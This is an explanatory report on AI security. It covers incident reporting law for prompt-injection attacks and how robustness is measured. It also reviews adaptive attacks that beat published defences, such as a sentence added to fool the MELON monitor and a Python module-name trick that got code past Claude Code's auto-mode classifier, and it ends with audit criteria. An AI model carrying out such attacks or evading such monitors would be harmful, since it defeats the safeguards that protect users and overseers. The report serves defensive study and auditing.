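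Suppose an applicant hides instructions in a CV and gains control of a hiring tool that can read 5,000 applications. The employer notices the next morning, before any data has left the system or anyone has made a hiring decision. The provider has no duty to report this under Article 73, and other employers using the same tool may not hear about it. If the next attacker uses the same flaw to copy the applications, the provider may have to report that attack.

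The Cyber Resilience Act closes part of the gap. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on users' systems. A company may therefore have to report an intrusion that has not yet hurt anyone.

Under the Act, a manufacturer has to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. Services that run entirely on a supplier's servers can fall outside the Act, unless a product depends on them to work.

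### Which laws would have covered Meta, Cline and EchoLeak?

The attacks on Meta and Cline and the discovery of EchoLeak all happened before August 2026, so neither Article 73 nor the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty applied to them. The table below shows how the rules of December 2026 would apply to the same facts, assuming Article 73 is already binding, which is uncertain.

| | Meta's support assistant | Cline | EchoLeak |
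|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Possibly | Probably | No |
| Data breach law | Yes | No sign that anyone took data | No known breach |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |

Because of data breach law, the public knows how many Instagram accounts Meta thinks the attackers entered. Meta planned to send notices 19 days after it discovered the attack, within Maine's 30-day limit. If any victims lived in the EU, Meta would also have had to tell a data protection authority there within 72 hours. But breach notices mainly cover what happened to people's data. Companies do not have to explain in them how the system failed, which other companies would need to know.

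Article 73 would not have added that information, because customer support is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Cyber Resilience Act might have, though not publicly. The Act covers software products such as the Instagram app, along with the remote processing they need to perform their functions. Meta could dispute whether the faulty account-recovery code counts as such processing.

The attack on Cline is the clearest example of an incident that the Cyber Resilience Act would cover. The Act's preamble describes a very similar severe incident, in which an attacker gets malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates. The software that Cline's attacker added was legitimate, but the attacker could have used the same access to deliver something malicious. Under the Act, Cline would have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the unauthorised release.

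The reporting period might have started a week earlier, when Cline heard of the anonymous claim to have its publishing keys. Stolen publishing keys could be used to put malicious code on users' computers, so a credible claim might already have required a warning. Having to decide whether to send one could have prompted Cline to test its old keys.

Cline gives its software away, but it is a company, so it would probably count as a manufacturer. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes a more limited duty for open-source stewards, organisations that support free software without selling it. If Cline were only a steward, it might have nothing to report yet, because ENISA refers to that duty as a future one.

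No law in the table would have required a report on EchoLeak, because there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. If a criminal had used the flaw to steal personal data, Microsoft would have had to tell the affected business customers, and each customer in the EU would then have had 72 hours to notify its data protection authority.

So the AI-specific reporting duties would probably not have led to a report on any of the three cases, partly because legislators were concerned with other dangers, such as discriminatory hiring software and catastrophic misuse. An office assistant that can read all of a company's email is a very attractive target for attackers, but the AI Act does not automatically classify it as high-risk.

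### Should companies have to report near misses?

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The Cyber Resilience Act lets companies report near misses voluntarily. Some people want this reporting to be mandatory for AI companies.

The case for mandatory reporting is strong once an attacker has gained control, even if no harm follows. If a law requires a report only after harm, the attacker's choice of what to install determines whether the weakness must be reported. Cline's attacker installed something harmless, so such a law would not have required a report. Near misses tend to be more common than disasters, so reporting them could help regulators learn about a method of attack before it hurts anyone. Mandatory reporting would also cover the embarrassing cases that companies prefer to hide.

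The most obvious objection is the number of reports. Suppose attackers send the furniture shop's chatbot 50 prompt injections a day, and one in a thousand gets it to use a tool as they want. The shop would file 18,250 reports a year, nearly all of them useless, if it had to report every attempt, but about 18 if it had to report only the successful ones. How the law defines a near miss therefore matters more than whether it uses the term.

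Another objection is that a collection of reports about unrepaired flaws would be useful to criminals. The Cyber Resilience Act creates the same risk, which is one reason it allows national teams to delay sharing. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for the technical details only after the company has fixed the flaw, though other companies would then have to wait for the warning.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and finds that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. The paper suggests a separate system for each goal. Article 73 of the EU AI Act combines the two goals, since the European Commission lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the article's aims.

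Experience in aviation suggests that people will report a great deal if they have little to fear. The same paper cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, even though reporting is voluntary. Pilots aren't blamed for these collisions, but a company has more to lose from admitting that its chatbot followed an attacker's instructions, so a voluntary scheme for AI would probably capture a much smaller share of incidents. Protection from punishment, as in EU aviation law, could narrow the difference.

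The best compromise is probably a narrow legal duty to report. A company would have to report when an attacker had obtained a working key, reached data they should not have, or got an agent to carry out an action, even if no harm followed. Reporting attempts that a filter blocked would stay voluntary, perhaps as monthly totals. The reports would be confidential, and the company would face a penalty for hiding an attack but not for reporting one. It would still be liable for any harm under other laws.

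The Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's five-day rule for breaches of general-purpose models already require some reports of this kind. The Act's reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to know whether companies comply or whether the authorities can use the reports.

A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for attacks, since a company that never checks its agent's tool calls will rarely discover a near miss. It would therefore work much better alongside a duty to log those calls. The AI Act's logging rules do not specifically require tool-call logs, even for the high-risk systems they will cover from December 2027.

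## How is resistance to attack measured, and how do current systems score?

Testers estimate how well a system would resist future attacks by attacking it themselves and counting how often they succeed. For an image classifier, they can sometimes also prove that no alteration to an image smaller than a certain size will fool it. They can't prove anything similar about everything an attacker might write to a language model, so a language model's score depends heavily on who attacked it, how many times they tried and what they counted as a success.

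### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a model gives the correct answer and no allowed change to the input makes it answer incorrectly. The tester decides which changes to allow. A typical rule limits each pixel's change to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody can try every allowed change. Even if each pixel of a 100 by 100 photograph could only stay the same or get slightly lighter or darker, the number of possible versions would have more than 4,700 digits. Testers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the true figure.

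Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack causes it to mislabel 300 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 60%. A better attack might also succeed on some of the other 600, so testing an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can flip the answer for one input. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If the tester can certify the correct answers for 450 of the photographs, robust accuracy is at least 45%. For the remaining 150 photographs, both the attack and the proof failed, and a better attack might still succeed.

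An upper bound on robust accuracy can make a weak model look strong if it is reported alone. For example, the quick attack described earlier shows only that the robust accuracy of Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network was at most 82.1%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cite that early work in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) when they warn that training against weak attacks quickly fails under adaptive ones.

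### Randomised smoothing

One well-known way to certify large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and chooses the label that most of the copies receive. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

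R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof works because changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most votes stay the same. At worst, a change of size d cuts the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a share. In this example, a change of 0.3 could cut the share from 90% to about 75%. The change would have to reach 0.64 to cut it to 50%, where the label might lose its majority.

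The radius limits the total change to the image, which is calculated by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A total of 0.64 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels changes each one by 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The attack on the linear classifier described earlier changed every pixel by 0.01, a total of 1.0, so this certificate would not have covered it. Turning a single pixel from black to white is also a change of 1.0. A sticker on a road sign usually changes the image by much more than the radius.

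The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The tester also has to estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label, the tester can be 95% confident only that p is above about 0.88, which reduces the radius to about 0.6. The noise tends to make the classifier less accurate, and each certificate requires running it hundreds or thousands of times.

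This kind of randomised smoothing also does not protect against poisoned training data or a prepared video that replaces the phone's camera feed. It is not suited to stopping prompt injection either, because an attacker can add whole paragraphs to an email, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Three success rates for language models and agents

Testers of language models mostly report attack success rates, either *per attempt* (the share of attempts that succeed) or *per task* (the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds). More attempts can raise the per-task rate but never lower it, so that rate means little unless the tester gives the number of attempts. The rate *after k attempts* is the per-task rate when the tester makes k attempts at each task.

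If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the rate after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. As in the earlier example of the malicious reviews, a rate of 1% per attempt therefore becomes about 63% after 100 attempts. But the same 1% can also describe a much safer agent:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Every task has a 1% chance of failing at each attempt | 1% of tasks always fail and the rest never do |
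| Success rate after 1 attempt | 1% | 1% |
| After 10 attempts | 10% | 1% |
| After 100 attempts | 63% | 1% |

Real agents fall in between. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 98% after 20. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder to attack than others. With the safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

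The attack success rate most relevant to a deployer depends on how often an attacker can try. A stranger who plants one review for a furniture shop's chatbot to read, and never sees its answers, has little chance to improve the attack. Khan could test his attack on a copy of Cline's project as often as he liked, so the rate after hundreds of attempts is more realistic for an attacker like him.

An agent that does nothing has a low attack success rate, so testers should also report *utility*, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack.

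### What zero successes can show

Suppose a tester makes 300 attack attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence, the tester can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. It takes about 3,000 failures to bring that limit down to 0.1%.

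This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. The second assumption is weaker, because an attacker will look for attacks the testers did not try.

### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to each defence, choosing a method they thought likely to work.

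In each of the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose something better. In one version, a language model learned from the scores to write stronger attacks. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising texts, and the program kept the best from each round. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

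Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the outside content. The standard attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of office-style tasks for agents, had a success rate as low as 1% against these two, but adaptive attacks succeeded above 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the success rate was 2% with standard attacks and 96% with adaptive ones. Three filters that look for malicious text let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

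The attack on a defence called MELON shows how an attack can be adapted to a specific defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes it to hidden instructions in the content. An attack program without information about this method still succeeded 76% of the time. When given details of how MELON worked, the program added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions. The second run then no longer repeated the action, and the success rate rose to 95%.

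On a selected subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%. A developer who runs only automated attacks could therefore miss many vulnerabilities.

These results do not measure how often criminals would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous computing power, and in the filter tests the attack program could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often cannot. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. But the study is strong evidence against judging a defence by a fixed list of old attacks. As with robust accuracy, other attacks might still succeed where one has failed. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes the same point about weak attacks, and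 describes using automated attackers designed to be as strong as possible.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in more human attackers than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants competed for money by trying to make AI agents break their rules. One goal was to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

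Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but many were clumsy attempts by people who were still learning. The total mainly shows that persistent attackers could find thousands of successful attacks on the leading agents of the time. It would be a poor estimate of the risk from a single malicious email.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a successor that concentrated on instructions hidden in outside content. It tested 13 models on 37 harmful behaviours over two weeks. The organisers disguised the models' names differently for each participant so that people could not all target a model with a bad reputation. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models to make the comparison fairer, so the results may not apply to the same models in normal use.

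Participants could see how the agent reacted before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so the success rate per submission can be much higher than the rate per attempt. If someone tries 100 attacks, submits the five that seem to have worked, and the judges accept four, the success rate is 4% per attempt but 80% per submission.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which people attack complete agent products. Deployers should learn more from this than from a test of the model alone, because a product includes the permissions and filters around the model.

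### Does training on more attacks make an agent safer?

Developers also use successful attacks for adversarial training, which teaches an agent to ignore them and finish the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a better-defended agent.

They compared two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models. On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or imitation of correct behaviour. They then attacked the trained copies on 40 new tasks with three methods that the copies had not seen, and reported the result for whichever method did best. These are the numbers of tasks on which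 that method succeeded:

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Mirko Zorz of Help Net Security summed this up in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) as training on more attacks leaving agents easier to hijack, but the comparison was with agents trained on the smaller collection. Training probably still helped, since Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks worked on all of them with an untrained Qwen3-4B.

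The evidence is also weaker than the three-out-of-four result suggests. For Llama-8B, the collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those two comparisons are poor tests of whether quantity matters. For Qwen3-4B, where the sizes differed a lot, the smaller collection did better in one comparison and the larger did slightly better in the other. The gap between 11 and 19 tasks is big enough to take seriously, but it could shrink if the study were repeated with more tasks. The study does show that a larger collection isn't reliably better.

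He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept finding the same few tricks. Once a tool has fooled the agent by pretending the user's task is finished, repeating that trick earns more reward than looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

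As a remedy, He and colleagues built a system called PIPETTE, which groups attacks by technique and gives the attacking model an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique it has not used before. Against models trained with PIPETTE, adaptive attackers with about 250 tries per task succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The result is promising, but it was reported by PIPETTE's own developers and covers only small models.

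The experiment also shows why testers need to measure utility. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before imitation training and only about 16% afterward, so its low number of hijacked tasks came with a large loss of utility. Qwen3-4B completed 62% before training and 65% after training with PIPETTE.

Large developers seem aware that tests can repeat the same techniques. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google's testing of Gemini 4 also rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published how many kinds it covered. A deployer who reads that a model has resisted thousands of attacks should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

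### Results from the system cards

A system card is a document describing how a developer tested its new model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, summarises the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including its results for attacks on coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the company's own attacking software and from Gray Swan. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports Google models' scores on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections.

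| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | 2.09% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's attacking software | Rate per query | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | Up to 15 per scenario | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
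| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | Gray Swan's benchmark | Not stated | 0% | 0.7% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5, had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

The most reliable comparisons, between two models from the same company on the same test, all show large improvements. The Gray Swan attacks succeed less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against its predecessor, and attacks on coding tasks succeed a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. The improvement goes back further at Google. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Current models are clearly much harder to hijack than earlier ones with the kinds of attack that developers test.

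### Why the companies' scores are hard to compare

The number of attempts could explain most of the gap between Gemini 4 Argon's 0.7% attack success rate and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%, which was measured over 15 attempts. If Argon's figure is a rate per attempt and the attempts are independent, it rises to 1 − 0.993¹⁵, or about 10%, after 15 attempts. Argon could then be slightly less resistant than Astra. If Google also allowed 15 attempts, Argon is far more resistant.

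The Claude figure is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, in which case attackers would succeed in about 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. It could also mean that attackers succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios when given 200 attempts at each, which would make the model extremely resistant.

Old attacks can also overstate a new model's resistance. The 1,810 Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's test come from competitions held in early 2026, so they predate Astra. The results show that Astra resists attacks that worked on earlier models, but an attacker who adapts to Astra may succeed more often. OpenAI's own test has a different weakness, because the company also uses the same family of attacking software, GPT-Red, to train its models. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it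 had kept out of training, which is a better check on whether the model's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

The form of the attack can change which model is most resistant. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 models by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for Opus 4.6, which reversed their order. The rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

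Settings also make a large difference to scores. In the same study, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate for longer conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. OpenAI ran the Gray Swan test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, but ran its jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards its products have, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Developers also choose which results to emphasise. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers Argon's resistance to prompt injection world class, but complains that Google's safety report changes which older model it compares Argon with so that Argon always wins. OpenAI stopped using two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Such tests no longer distinguish between models, so dropping them is reasonable, but it makes long-term progress harder to follow.

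Newer models are not always more robust. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its November 2026 models less resistant to jailbreaks and made them more cautious about high-risk requests, which partly compensated. A deployer should therefore repeat its own tests after every model update.

### Four tests of one product

Test results can vary widely even for a single product, as they do for Anthropic's Claude Code. In its auto mode, a classifier decides whether to block each action the agent tries to take, so the user doesn't have to approve every one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports three tests, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran a fourth.

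| Tester | What they tried | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 72 indirect prompt injections, 10 times each | The attack reached its goal | 0% |
| Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions | The classifier missed the attack | 7%, after improvements |
| Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | The classifier allowed the command | 11% |
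| Rehberger | An attack designed to get past auto mode | The attacker's code ran | 80%, from a small sample |

The first test measured the model and the classifier together, so an attack that the model ignored counted as failed even if the classifier would have missed it. Without auto mode or other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. With so few successes to prevent, the test could barely measure whether auto mode adds protection.

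By the 3/n rule, 720 failed attacks with no successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But these were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If a scenario tends to fail every time or succeed every time, the evidence is closer to 72 attempts, and the limit is about 4%. The attacks were also not adapted to the models or the classifier under test, because Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

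The same attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic paid for the comparison and acknowledges that OpenAI has since updated that mode.

The second and third tests measured the classifier alone, on actions that were already harmful, so they are the better guide to what happens once an attacker has fooled the model. A miss rate of 7% or 11% is too high for the classifier to be the only protection, but human approval did much worse. In the third test, Anthropic slipped the same dangerous commands into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped only 13.6% of the commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which supports the suspicion that people stop reading carefully after approving many harmless actions.

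Willison (2026) describes Rehberger's attack, which exploited ordinary Python behaviour. It got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run a harmless-looking program in the same folder. The program loaded a standard Python component, which in turn loaded the attacker's code from a file in the archive that had the same name as another standard component. According to Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits*, the task looked like a routine request to summarise a web page, and nobody had independently confirmed the success rate.

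The 0% and the 80% can both be accurate. Trajectory Labs tested many attacks built for an older model, while Rehberger tested one he had built for auto mode. His result can't show how often attacks succeed in general, and Anthropic may be able to block his particular attack. But criminals can also buy a subscription and practise on the current product, so the risk from a determined attacker is probably much higher than Trajectory Labs' test suggests.

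## What do auditors look for when they assess robustness?

When test results differ as widely as Claude Code's, a company that wants to know whether its system is secure enough has to decide which results count and what level is acceptable. An auditor does this by comparing the system with requirements that everyone knew before testing began.

### Criterion, evidence, test and finding

The *criterion* is the requirement, for example that a shop's chatbot can send email only to the address on the customer's account. The *evidence* might be the email tool's code, settings and log. In the *test*, the auditor checks the evidence against the running system, perhaps by trying to get the chatbot to email a different address. The *finding* is the auditor's conclusion about whether the system met the criterion and, if not, why and what could happen as a result.

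A red team can work without criteria, but its report is then hard to interpret. Five successful attacks might be trivial if they only made a chatbot recommend unattractive products, or disastrous if they gave attackers access to customers' accounts.

People also use the word "audit" for looser arrangements. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release the models.

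### What an auditor asks for

An auditor should start with the threat model and check that it fits how people use the system. For Meta's support assistant, the relevant attacker was someone who knew a stranger's username and could disguise their location, so a long analysis of altered pixels would have been useless. MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a guide to choosing and assessing security controls, draws on the attack techniques in ATLAS, which at least makes auditors less likely to overlook a known method.

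Auditors next look for an inventory of the data the system reads, the tools it can use and the permissions that give it this access. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security, requires an inventory of deployed AI systems and a catalogue of trusted data sources. The auditor should compare the inventory with what the system's keys actually allow, and then check what else shares the system's storage. A list of what Cline's bot could do would have looked harmless, because the danger came from a cache the bot shared with the publishing workflow.

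Robustness tests have to be carried out by capable attackers. In July 2025, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they found two conventional software flaws and at first thought the product's defences made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way to hijack the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Someone testing the agent with a list of old prompts would almost certainly have missed this attack.

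Each test result should be recorded with the model's version, instructions and permissions, because a good score may no longer apply once any of these change. Auditors also need logs that let them reconstruct an event, and can test the logs by choosing a past event and asking staff to explain it from them.

For past incidents, the auditor should ask for proof that the flaw was fixed, which usually means repeating the attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found flaws in OpenAI's production safeguards. According to the article, OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws, but they had not verified the fixes. An auditor would normally keep such a finding open.

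Finally, auditors check that someone is responsible for each tool and each remaining risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to review risks that the customer's suppliers have not fully dealt with. A company may reasonably accept some of these risks, but a record of that acceptance is of little use unless it describes the risk, gives an expiry date and names a person with the authority to switch the system off.

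### Article 15 and its unfinished standards

The main legal criterion for high-risk AI systems in the EU is Article 15 of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus postponed until at least December 2027. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but gives no number for any of them.

The article also separates robustness from resistance to deliberate attacks. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, deals with attacks and names poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar line between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness. An auditor who reads that a system has passed its robustness tests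 should therefore ask whether they included deliberate attacks, since they may have covered only problems such as blurred photographs and missing data.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and the metrics they used. Article 13 adds that the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, but it does not prescribe a metric, so a provider could report an attack success rate after one attempt or after a hundred. For most of the listed uses, the provider can also check its own compliance without an outside auditor's approval.

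European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard.

The European standard on attacks against AI systems, *prEN 18282*, is not ready. CEN-CENELEC released it for comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, and plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. Luxembourg's official quality website, Portail Qualité, also lists the standards on risk management and logging as unfinished. The finished standards include one for quality management and one for the competence of professional AI ethicists.

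The draft standard prEN 18282 is far more specific than Article 15. It has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each attack the article names. Its testing chapter covers what the attacker is assumed to know, which changes to a system require new tests, and what counts as a pass. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name, but its section on threats to generative models is only about a page long. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in writing.

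The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards, but attackers exploit both kinds of weakness. An auditor who applied only this draft could have approved the models' defences at both Meta and Cline and missed the conventional faults that caused most of the damage.

### Other sources of criteria

Most chatbots and office assistants fall outside Article 15, so their auditors have to use voluntary criteria or the terms of a contract. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published one of the earliest sets of criteria, the AIC4 catalogue, in 2021. It covers cloud services that use machine learning and requires providers to include AI-specific attacks in their risk management. AIC4 is now mostly of historical interest. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* states that the office will not update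 it while international work continues.

In July 2026 BSI released a draft of a new framework, A5, for comment until the end of August. The framework's first module applies to any technology and any use, according to *A5* (2026) by the security company usd. The audit method follows ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to give opinions on things other than financial accounts.

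The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021. The framework groups its questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and suggests audit procedures. The questions are still useful, especially those about who is responsible for a system, but they were written before chatbots could change accounts and send email.

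ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can be certified to it, but the certificate covers the management system, not a particular chatbot's resistance to attack. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates, and the German standards institute lists a draft European version (DIN, 2026). Guidance on designing schemes to assess the AI systems themselves is less advanced. A draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (DIN, 2026), was open for comment until November.

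The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to describing how to measure robustness. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways of assessing the robustness of neural networks, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to certify a network's answers. Like randomised smoothing, formal methods suit image classifiers much better than language models.

For a support chatbot, the most practical starting point is probably EN 304 223, a baseline for AI security from the European standards body ETSI. It became a full European standard around the beginning of 2026, replacing a technical specification from 2025. It calls for threat modelling, an inventory of assets, security testing before release and logs of what the system and its users do. It also treats a major update as a new version that needs new tests.

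| Source | Status in December 2026 | What it demands on resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | In law, but not yet applicable | An "appropriate" result, with no threshold |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Tests with acceptance criteria, alongside documented measures |
| BSI's AIC4 | No longer updated | The provider's own analysis, safeguards and stated limits |
| GAO framework | In use since 2021 | Answers to questions, with evidence |
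| ISO/IEC 42001 | Current | A documented process for managing risk |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Current | Methods for measuring or proving robustness, mainly of neural networks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Current | Testing, but no maximum attack success rate |

None of these sources gives a pass mark that applies to every system. That is sensible, because an attack success rate of 1% could be harmless for a chatbot that recommends lamps and unacceptable for one that resets passwords. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold for each use, and if the company chooses it after seeing the results, the audit will prove very little.

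### An audit of nine Dutch government algorithms

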